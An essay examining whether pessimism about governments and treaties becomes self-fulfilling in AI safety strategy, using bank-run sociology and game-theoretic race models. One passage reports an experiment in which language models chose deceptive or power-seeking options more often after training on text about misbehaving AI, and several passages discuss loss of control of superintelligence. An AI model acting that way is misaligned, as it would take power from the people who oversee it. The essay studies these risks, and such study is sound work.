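# Is Pessimism About Institutions Self-Fulfilling in AI Safety Strategy?

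## What does it mean for pessimism about institutions to be self-fulfilling?

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in it fear a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Institutional pessimism, which some of them share, is the expectation that governments, international bodies and companies will fail to govern dangerous AI adequately. This forecast may be right or wrong, but critics also complain that safety advocates (the researchers, campaigners, funders and company staff who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI) help to cause the failure by expecting it.

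Suppose an advocate who could help draft a treaty limiting the training of the most powerful AI systems decides that governments will never sign one, and spends ten years on other work. Others with the same skills reason the same way. When a government takes an interest, it has no draft text, no way to check compliance and nobody who has talked to the other side. The treaty fails because nobody did this work, and the advocate takes the failure as evidence of good judgment. But if the great powers would have refused any draft, the treaty would have failed anyway and the advocate would have been right. Someone who sees only the failure cannot tell whether the missing work caused it.

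### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the idea its name and its standard example. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that the fictitious Last National Bank is insolvent, although it is in good health. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and since no bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank becomes insolvent. Predictions about nature don't have this effect. A forecast of the return of Halley's comet, for example, doesn't change its orbit. Merton also describes two nations that think war between them is inevitable, and each arms in response to the other's "defensive" moves until war comes. Afterwards the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having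 been right from the start.

It is hard to call a belief about an undrafted treaty "false", because the treaty's prospects depend on what people go on to do. Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem with a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would change if only the belief changed. If a bank would have failed even with calm depositors, their panic was not self-fulfilling. Biggs also requires that some of the people involved mistake the belief for a mere reflection of the facts. That requirement matters less here, because a strategist may know that doubts about a treaty weaken it and still have them.

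A belief is fully self-fulfilling only if it causes what it predicts, and the event would have been absent, or much less likely, without it. Many beliefs move the outcome towards what they predict but not far enough to make themselves true, and these are better described as self-reinforcing. Teachers' expectations are a well-measured example. Researchers have told teachers at the start of a school year that certain pupils, whom the researchers had picked at random, showed special promise. In the studies that Biggs reviews, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests, so that 63% of them scored above the median of the other pupils. An effect of that size does not turn a weak pupil into a brilliant one.

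A prediction can also change behaviour in a way that stops the predicted event from happening, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. An early piece of AI pessimism was intended to work this way. *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that was among the first organisations to work on the danger from superintelligence. It opens by quoting David Victor, a professor of international relations, on the measures needed to hold global warming to two degrees: "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet". The post applies Victor's verdict to advanced AI and concludes that a civilization so poorly suited to the task will have to start earlier, try harder and spend more. If enough people took that advice and it worked, the forecast would fail because people had believed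 it. The effect of a pessimistic belief therefore depends on how people respond to it. A low estimate of a treaty's chances can lead some advocates to give up and others to lobby their foreign ministry.

### Civilizational adequacy

The question in the MIRI post was about "civilizational competence", and the post's most everyday example was organ donation. Countries that enrol donors by default get far more of them, and the policy is easy to copy, yet a room of influential people agreed that it was obviously good and would never happen. The related term that caught on, "civilizational adequacy", refers to how competently a society's institutions respond to a problem they could solve. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI and one of the first writers on AI risk, whose book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about how to work out where a society will succeed or fail at pursuing a widely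 shared goal.

*Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, uses the Bank of Japan as its leading case. The Bank kept to its policy even though well-known economists had said for years that it was creating too little money, the government had pressed it to change course, and trillions of dollars were at stake. Yudkowsky attributes this to incentives. Only the Bank could set the policy, its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and no outsider could profit by correcting the mistake. Under such conditions, Yudkowsky argues, nobody should be surprised that trained professionals get it wrong, or that an amateur can tell which critics are right. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky got the Japanese case wrong and that the mistake undermines a key point of the book.

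This account complicates the charge that pessimism is self-fulfilling. If an institution fails because of the incentives of the people who run it, outsiders' attitudes have little effect on the outcome. For example, greater optimism among bloggers would not have loosened Japanese monetary policy. A pessimist who follows Yudkowsky can therefore argue that they are describing a cause of failure without contributing to it.

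In a later chapter of the book, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky (2017) also warns against taking this too far. He considers why American hospitals kept giving sick infants a feeding formula that damaged their livers when a better one existed. Some parents drove for hours every month to fetch the better product from a hospital in Boston, which is hard to reconcile with the cynical explanation that parents do not much care about their babies. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error "false cynicism", and observes that people who look for inadequacy carelessly will find it everywhere, whether or not it is there. He also reframes the main question as how much effort it would take to do better by a given amount. That leaves room for belief to matter, since people decide how much effort to make partly by guessing whether it will be worthwhile.

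### Two kinds of pessimism

People who expect AI to end badly usually doubt that humanity can solve the alignment problem, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. They usually also doubt that humanity can decide collectively not to build an AI that might wipe it out. Olle Häggström (2024) separates these two doubts in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, crediting Yudkowsky for the distinction. Institutional pessimism overlaps heavily with the second, but it also includes more ordinary doubts, such as whether a regulator will enforce its rules.

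Häggström distinguishes pessimism about alignment from pessimism about agreement because a collective decision is mostly a social matter. Whether a training method keeps a powerful system under control depends on the method and the system, but whether two companies or two countries will both hold back depends partly on what each expects the other to do. A participant who expects the rest to press on has less reason to stop. Häggström therefore considers undue pessimism about agreement far more dangerous than an equal misjudgment about alignment. How much these expectations matter depends on what the participants want, since one who would race whatever the others did is not responding to beliefs about them.

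Häggström says in a footnote that the contrast is one of degree, since pessimism about alignment can demoralise the people working on it and so might also be partly self-fulfilling. Häggström expects this effect to be much smaller, because the problem is useful to solve and so interesting that researchers will keep working on it even when the outlook is grim. This is a reasonable guess about researchers' motives, but the claim depends on it.

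Häggström notes that doubt about alignment can also make people work harder for agreement. MIRI is an example. In *The Problem*, MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and gives this as a reason for governments to respond quickly. Deep pessimism about the technology can therefore lead an advocate to work full-time on institutions.

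Since Häggström wrote, researchers have tested another way pessimism about alignment might fulfill itself. Language models are trained on text that includes a lot of writing about AI that deceives or seizes power, and they could learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different data, then gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

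The evidence of harm here is weaker than the evidence of benefit. The extra documents about bad AI made no difference on questions from sources they had not covered. After the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. The benefit of good examples persisted after that training. So Häggström's contrast needs some qualification, since what people write about alignment may influence how models behave. But these experiments give little reason to think that pessimistic writing dooms the technical project, and the remedy they suggest, adding good examples to the training text, doesn't require anyone to become more hopeful.

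### How much can a belief do?

Some invented numbers help here. They illustrate the logic and are not estimates of anything. Suppose that people work harder for an institution the likelier they think it is to succeed, so that

chance of success = *a* + *b* × (believed chance of success).

Here *a* is the chance that remains when everyone expects failure, and *b* is the amount that belief can add, by way of effort.

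If *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.10, the chance is still 20% when everyone puts it at 0%, so their belief is badly wrong. A belief of about 22% would match the chance it produces. Believing 0% instead lowers the chance by only about two percentage points, so the pessimism reinforces itself only weakly.

Now let *a* be 0.05 and *b* be 0.80. If people believe the chance of success is 25%, they are right, since 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.25. If they believe 0%, the chance is 5%, which is four-fifths lower, and they will nearly always see the failure they expected. But most of those failures would have happened anyway. The institution fails 95 times in 100 when everyone believes 0% and 75 times when everyone believes 25%, so pessimism accounts for 20 of the 95 failures. It accounts for 80 of them if the comparison is with everyone being certain of success, because the chance would then be 85%. Anyone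 who calls pessimism self-fulfilling therefore needs to say which belief people should have held instead, and a critic who wants them to be certain of success is asking them to believe something that would also be false.

The example also favours the optimist because pessimism fades if people keep revising their beliefs to match the true chance. Suppose they notice that the chance is 5% and raise their belief from 0% to 5%. More of them set to work, and the chance rises to 9%. They revise again, and it rises to 12.2%. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the chance climbs back towards 25%. Excess confidence decays in the same way, from 100% to 85% to 73%. Something similar happens in practice. Biggs reports that the effects of teachers' expectations seem to fade over later school years. In another experiment, researchers showed users of a music website an inverted popularity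 ranking. This changed what people downloaded, but the very best songs gradually climbed again.

Pessimism does lasting harm, then, only if something blocks the recovery, such as a threshold. Suppose a treaty is worthless without a minimum number of committed governments, so it has an 80% chance of success if people put its chances at 50% or more, and a 5% chance otherwise. Then forecasts of 80% and 5% would each prove correct, and people who start at 5% could revise their views honestly and still stay there. Merton's bank is of this type. Merton thought exhortation would not cure the problem, and his remedy was to change the institution so that fear no longer mattered. After the United States introduced federal deposit insurance, along with other banking laws, bank suspensions fell to an average of 28 a year, from more than two thousand a year around the crash of 1929.

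Another is irreversible loss. If the institution gets only one attempt, and its failure results in an AI system that nobody can switch off, there is no second round to learn from. The last is a shortage of time. In the example above, people who start from 0% need fifteen rounds to come within one point of 25%, which is a long time if each round is a legislative session or a cycle of negotiations. Real learning would be slower still, because people see only whether a treaty failed, and forecasters who gave it a 5% chance and a 25% chance of success would both have expected it to fail.

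### Four conditions

Pessimism about an institution causes the failure it predicts only if the belief changes what people do, their actions matter to the institution, others don't compensate, and the institution could otherwise have worked.

Pessimism about institutions is self-fulfilling only if it changes what people do, and it may not. Biggs raises this problem with one of Merton's own examples, the white Americans who denied black children decent schools, claiming that they were less intelligent. Changing their minds about intelligence might not have changed the schools, because the belief may have been an excuse for hostility that had other causes. Similarly, people who stayed out of AI policy might have done so even if they had thought better of governments. A mathematician who would rather write proofs than attend meetings, for example, may cite the hopelessness of politics even if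 it didn't affect their choice.

Whether the behaviour matters depends on who holds the belief. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets out a model of a bank run in which some depositors are "sleepy" and never withdraw. If there are enough of them, the bank stays open even when everyone else panics. A treaty depends mainly on ministers, officials and voters, most of whom have never read any of the safety literature. Pessimism among a small group of specialists can make it fail only if they supply something scarce, such as technical drafting or testimony that legislators trust.

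People with a stake in the result often offset the effects of others' pessimism. Strong banks that suffered runs often survived because their owners put in money, other banks lent to them, or they suspended withdrawals while an examiner checked their books. Similarly, an advocate who leaves policy work may free the post for someone more hopeful.

Merton's own example has fared worst on the last condition, that the institution could have worked. The bank-run model shows why this condition matters. In one example (the figures are again invented), a bank has $10 in cash and $90 in loans, and owes its depositors $90. A forced closure would destroy a fifth of the loans' value. If the loans turn out to be worth less than $80, the bank cannot repay everyone and will fail even without a run. If they are worth more than $100, even a closed bank could pay in full, so depositors have no reason to run.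 Depositors' beliefs decide the outcome only when the loans are worth between $80 and $100, because a run can then bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

Few failed banks seem to have been in that zone. Correia and colleagues find that, historically in the United States, failed banks' assets covered only about 75% of what the banks owed, even where there had been a run. This suggests that most were already insolvent, unless closure destroyed a lot of value. A Richmond Fed summary of their research reports their estimate that fewer than 8% of banks that failed before federal deposit insurance could plausibly have been solvent and brought down by a run. Later inspection showed that the Bank of the United States, Milton Friedman's favourite example of a "perfectly good bank" destroyed by panic, had been hiding bad property loans and fraud.

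In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) then used old newspapers to identify 3,984 runs between 1863 and 1934, including those that banks survived. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while the strongest tenth seldom did. The runs closest to Merton's parable are the 53 that began with misinformation or confusion. Of these, 11% ended in failure, and the banks that failed were already weak or fraudulent. False rumours still did some damage. Banks that survived a run of any kind saw deposits and loans shrink by about 7% of their earlier assets, and the contraction lasted more than four years, although the effect was small in strong banks. This evidence suggests that the fear of failure was usually self-reinforcing but only occasionally fully self-fulfilling.

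Banks had rescuers close at hand, which an AI agreement may lack. The larger difference is that an economist can look up how much a failed bank's loans brought in and judge whether the bank was sound before the panic. A treaty that nobody drafted leaves no such records, so we have to judge whether it could have worked from what the parties wanted and how similar agreements fared when people tried them.

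## When does expecting rivals to race make racing the rational choice?

Predicting a race can help cause one only if the countries and companies that might build superintelligence would hold back as long as the others did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to work out when they would.

### Three games

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace compares three simple games in which two players each choose to build advanced AI or pass. In all three, a player loses one unit by building. In the ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race", building destroys everything, so if anyone builds, both players lose ten units on top of any unit lost by building. In the "safety-or-suicide race", if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance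 of that destruction, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. The table gives the average payoffs, yours first and your rival's second.

| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| You build, rival passes | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| You pass, rival builds | −10, 9 | −10, −11 | −10, −1 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

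In the arms race, building is better for you whatever your rival does. You get 9 instead of 0 if the rival passes, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players build and lose one unit each, although both would be better off if both passed. In the suicide race, passing is always better, even if a reckless rival builds.

In the safety-or-suicide race, your best choice is to copy your rival. If the rival passes, you get 0 by passing and −1 by building. If the rival builds, you get −10 by passing and −6 by building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and writers on AI often call it a trust dilemma. The outcome is stable if both players pass or both build, meaning that neither can do better by switching alone.

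Grace concludes that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compared them to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person sprints, reasoning that someone else might sprint anyway and would be clumsier about it. The companies are plainly racing, but this doesn't settle the question, because people can race hard even when going fast is not clearly in their own selfish interest, as Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race*.

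### How much suspicion it takes

Grace chose these numbers for convenience, but the game is easy to extend. The extension here is only an illustration and doesn't estimate anything about the real world. Let *d* be the chance of destruction once anyone builds. The expected payoff is then 9 − 20*d* for building alone and −1 − 10*d* for building when the rival also builds. The payoff for passing is 0 if the rival also passes and −10 if the rival builds, because the player who passes then loses ten units either to the rival or to the disaster.

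Building is better whatever the rival does if *d* is below 0.45, and passing is better whatever the rival does if *d* is above 0.9. Between those values, the better choice depends on how likely you think your rival is to build. Building is better if you put that probability above 2 − 0.9/*d*, which is 20% when *d* is 0.5, 50% when it is 0.6 and about 71% when it is 0.7.

Suppose *d* is 0.5 and each player thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will build. As in the run on Merton's bank, their suspicion brings about what they feared. Both build, lose an average of six units each, and conclude that they were right to be suspicious. If each had put the chance at 10%, neither would have built, and their trust would have looked equally well founded.

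The result depends on how bad the outcomes are. In Grace's numbers, defeat by a rival is exactly as bad as destruction, and many people would disagree. If destruction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower boundary falls from 0.45 to about 0.08, so expectations matter even when the technology is much less dangerous. The upper boundary stays at 0.9 because, once the rival is building, the danger exists whatever you do, and your choice only affects who wins if everyone survives.

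Fear of defeat, by contrast, makes trust easier to break but does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If defeat means losing 20 units instead of ten, and destruction still means losing ten, the lower boundary remains 0.45. But when *d* is 0.5, the suspicion needed to start a race falls from 20% to 10%.

Expecting a race can therefore cause one only among players who already think the technology is fairly dangerous. With Grace's original payoffs, a government that puts *d* at 0.05 will build even if it is certain that its rival won't. If one government puts *d* at 0.6 and its rival puts it at 0.2, the rival will build regardless, and the first government is right to expect that. Reassuring the rival would not stop it from building, but evidence about the danger might.

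### The argument for a trust dilemma

People who want the United States to race towards superintelligence usually argue that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument. They also assume that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous for the states taking part.

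Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, because racing carries three dangers. A nuclear-armed rival that saw a decisive advantage coming would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its owner might lose control of a system that could defeat the world's armies, since such a system would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. And if its makers did keep control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

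Their own example shows how an expectation about a rival can decide whether a country races. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it counts Chinese supremacy as no better than loss of control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. If it had put China's chance at 5%, the same reasoning would have favored waiting.

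In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Restraint is therefore rational even under heavy suspicion, whereas in Grace's game with *d* at 0.5 it stops being rational once suspicion passes 20%. Both games are trust dilemmas, so knowing that a game is a trust dilemma is not enough to tell how much harm a pessimist could do.

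The argument depends on assumptions that Katzke and Futerman do not defend. It answers the case for racing to military supremacy, but has less force against a government that wants AI mainly for economic growth. The danger to liberal democracy would not deter an autocrat, or leaders who expect to hold the new power themselves. A state that is sure it can control its AI will give little weight to the danger of losing control.

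If they are right, though, an agreement needs less policing than people often suppose, because verification in a trust dilemma works by reassuring each side and does not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because the data centres needed to train superintelligence would be huge and visible from outside. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread the training across many sites or use far less computing power.

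A RAND report reaches a more conditional result. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most work. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that sticks to normal development while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma if

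(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma if *c* is the larger. For example (the numbers are again invented), if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the left-hand side is 20. A danger worth 10 units would not stop either country from accelerating. A danger worth 30 would, provided that each trusted the other.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one reaches AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and countries do better under normal development in the meantime, restraint can last even when the prize outweighs the danger, because each country can punish cheating by accelerating. That threat works only if the other side believes it, so expectations matter again. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and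 misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

In every version that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, but this does not hold in all models. Grace built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half the value of each player's safety work passes to the other. In one setting, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. The best reply is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because a somewhat safer victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of one's own. Grace doubts that these models are very good, but they show that someone certain that a rival will race may still have good reason not to.

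### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the two states to be unequal. Their model has four main variables:

- the capability gap, meaning how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if coming second costs nothing to 1 if the winner takes all
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win, which counts as 1
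- technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome of the race harder to predict from the gap

Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe but slow, or races. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. This figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgment about the risk of catastrophe in a broad sense, based on surveys of AI researchers but not taken directly from any survey answer. In those surveys, the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents give at least a 10% chance to comparably bad outcomes.

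They find four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because catastrophe would be so damaging. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's lead more than it fears catastrophe. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to catch up. In Trust, each state races if it expects the other to race, and otherwise pauses.

Trust is the only world in the model with two stable outcomes, and the only one where a pessimistic belief can fulfil itself, because the rival's behaviour can confirm a state's misjudgement of it. In the other worlds, a state may misjudge its rival and make a bad move, but the rival's behaviour will then expose the mistake.

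For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, at the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, the formulas imply that both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these values, the choice depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. If the harm is twice the value of a safe win, a state should race once it thinks there is more than a 21% chance that its rival will. If the harm is five times that value, it should race only if it thinks the chance is above 80%.

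The range narrows as one state pulls ahead, and it disappears when the frontrunner has about a 79% chance of winning a race in which both sides behave alike. This suggests that mistrust does the most harm between close competitors. The range also depends on the assumed risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead of 15%, Trust covers only costs between about 2.9 and 5.2.

Roussel and colleagues think that the world is moving towards a stable pause because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, the international summits on AI safety and the government institutes that followed. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show how the American or Chinese leadership weighs catastrophe against supremacy. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel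 and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

The model also assumes that both states know how much harm a catastrophe would cause, and it leaves out politics within each country. The paper lists both issues as future work. They matter here because a government's view of the danger is itself a belief, and officials, companies and voters may disagree about it.

### The case for a true prisoner's dilemma

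Some writers think that no amount of trust would help. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) observes that many shared problems become easier with time. Countries that overfish, for example, eventually have fewer fish to fight over, and they can watch the stock collapse and punish each other for cheating. The post argues that AGI lacks these advantages because the prize doesn't shrink, a lead may be invisible from outside, and there may be only one round.

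The post ranks the outcomes for each player from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Racing alone scores 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and restraint while the rival races 1. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so distrust plays no part in the outcome. This holds even if the prize isn't real, as long as the decision-makers believe in it.

The commentator Hunter Ash argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and each side refrains because the other could retaliate. In Ash's view, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back from building AGI has nothing to retaliate with.

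The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers Ash with a model much like Grace's. In this model, the chance of doom at which the race becomes a trust dilemma depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much trust is needed, as the extension of Grace's game showed. The post notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

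A commenter on the post objected that, for someone who values what could be done with all the resources of the universe, victory could be as good as extinction is bad. The commenter added that a leader who hopes AI will defeat ageing may see speed as a matter of life and death. If victory is as good as doom is bad, the dilemma changes only at a 50% chance of doom, and Ash is roughly right.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Why AGI is not like climate change* also says that the top payoff, for racing while the other side holds back, assumes that the racer can control what it builds. If racing makes loss of control likely, winning loses its value and the game moves towards a trust dilemma. So the dispute is mainly about how dangerous the people in charge think the technology is, and how much they want to win. If they think it is fairly safe, they are in a prisoner's dilemma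 for now, and a pessimist who expects them to race is correct and does no harm by saying so. Evidence of danger could change their situation, but encouraging them to trust each other could not.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing. The description could lead governments to cut corners on safety and treat rivals as enemies, and the rivals could respond in kind. The United States has since adopted the language of a race as official policy.

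Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a one-sided story is driving this policy. They do not find that China publicly talks or acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote a later conclusion by Ó hÉigeartaigh that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that if the story takes hold, China may feel compelled to race, which would make the story self-fulfilling.

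The evidence about China is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that in late 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. American officials have some reason to take this plan seriously, even though it is a company's plan and not a national programme. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about a project that a government would want to hide.

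Talk of a race has a clearer effect on domestic regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies use such talk to argue against regulation. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI told the government that it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

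It is hard to say how much of this comes from belief. Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying to technology companies, which would gain from lighter regulation whether or not China was racing. The stated belief may only be an excuse, as with Merton's segregated schools. If so, correcting it would change the companies' arguments, but perhaps not the policy.

People have sometimes been wrong about being in a race. Physicists such as Leo Szilard, many of them refugees from the Nazis, urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. According to the forum essay *Are you really in a race?*, Hitler decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. German officials thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American effort continued and at its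 peak consumed 0.4% of US economic output in a year.

The fear of a German bomb was not self-fulfilling, since Germany never joined the race. The American project was secret, so Germany had little to respond to. But the fear did help start a race with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of secrets stolen from the American project.

The physicists' aims may also have differed from their government's. Many of them wanted a bomb only if Hitler might get one, so their choice resembled a trust dilemma. The government continued the project after the German threat had gone, and used the bomb against Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, asked to leave once it became clear in late 1944 that there was none. Few colleagues did the same. A project that starts because of a false belief can therefore continue after the belief is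 corrected.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) judges that the physicists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. One reviewer in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* argues that the Americans could be confident that there was no German bomb only after they reached German scientists. An honest estimate of a rival's intentions can therefore be badly wrong for years.

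In the late 1950s, American analysts believed there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. *Are you really in a race?*, citing the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, reports that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages".

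The United States had meanwhile hurried to build missiles of its own. The Soviet Union began its large build-up some years later, as one would expect if the American programme had provoked it, but Soviet leaders might have built those missiles anyway. The essay's guess that American fear brought the weapons forward by about five years is plausible, but no one can observe how the Cold War would have gone without that fear. At most, the fear looks like a self-reinforcing belief.

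The clearest example of misplaced distrust is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its own programme, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason the Soviet Union violated the treaty by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Americans in fact complied, but the treaty provided for no inspections that might have corrected the Soviet mistake.

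The essay collects these cases to warn against imaginary races, so they are not a fair sample. It also notes errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would take a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. The cases show that mistaken expectations can drive dangerous programmes, but not how often this happens or whether people usually overestimate their rivals.

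### Whose expectations count?

All these games are about the beliefs of the players, the governments and companies that decide whether to build. Most safety advocates are not players, so their pessimism can cause a race only if it changes a player's decision.

Experts have sometimes had that kind of influence. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Leo Szilard, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. But Roosevelt did not approve the full programme until October 1941, when much of the world was already at war. During the missile gap, RAND analysts shared the Air Force's alarm, while officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts. In that case, at least, the experts who prevailed agreed with a powerful institution that wanted the missiles.

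Safety advocates who despair of treaties are in a different position from these experts. Their claim that governments cannot agree to stop may suit those who want to race, but officials can hear the same claim from technology companies and military strategists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty fanciful in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though the timing does not show that the essay influenced the commission.

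Expectations about competitors affect the race more directly inside the companies, where leaders use them to decide what to build. Several of these leaders have publicly accepted that AI could cause human extinction. With Grace's original payoffs, someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% would build regardless of what competitors did. If doom is ten times as bad as defeat, the same person would hold back if they trusted competitors to do the same. Evidence that advocates' pessimism contributes to the race would have to include people like this who were willing to hold back if others did, but chose to build because advocates persuaded them that nobody else would hold back.

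## Did low expectations of government keep safety advocates out of policy work?

Most safety advocates have no say in whether a company builds superintelligence, but they do choose what to work on. Critics say that for years advocates expected so little of governments that they did not work on policy, so officials had few people to consult when they took an interest. Several advocates have written about what they did in those years and why.

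### A double standard of ambition

Grace's December 2022 essay comparing arms races with suicide races opens with the complaint that people who feared extinction from AI had long dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. In Grace's parody of the conversation, people who think AI might kill everyone spend a decade and a half trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then give up. When others ask whether they should try to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they may be arrogant but they aren't delusional.

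Grace objected that these safety advocates put enormous effort into very hard technical problems but treated difficulty in politics as a reason not to start. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular way of slowing AI was wise, but wanted people to think hard about the options before dismissing them.

The essay lists ten arguments that people gave against trying, three of them from the blogger Scott Alexander. Three of the ten are plainly pessimistic about institutions: the whole world can't coordinate, advocates could never persuade enough people, and regulators know too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. Two more are close to this kind of pessimism. One is that slowing American companies would give the lead to more reckless developers, and the other is that any delay would only postpone death by a few years. The other five have little to do with governments. For instance,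 some people thought that fast progress now would make later progress smoother and safer, or that advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity.

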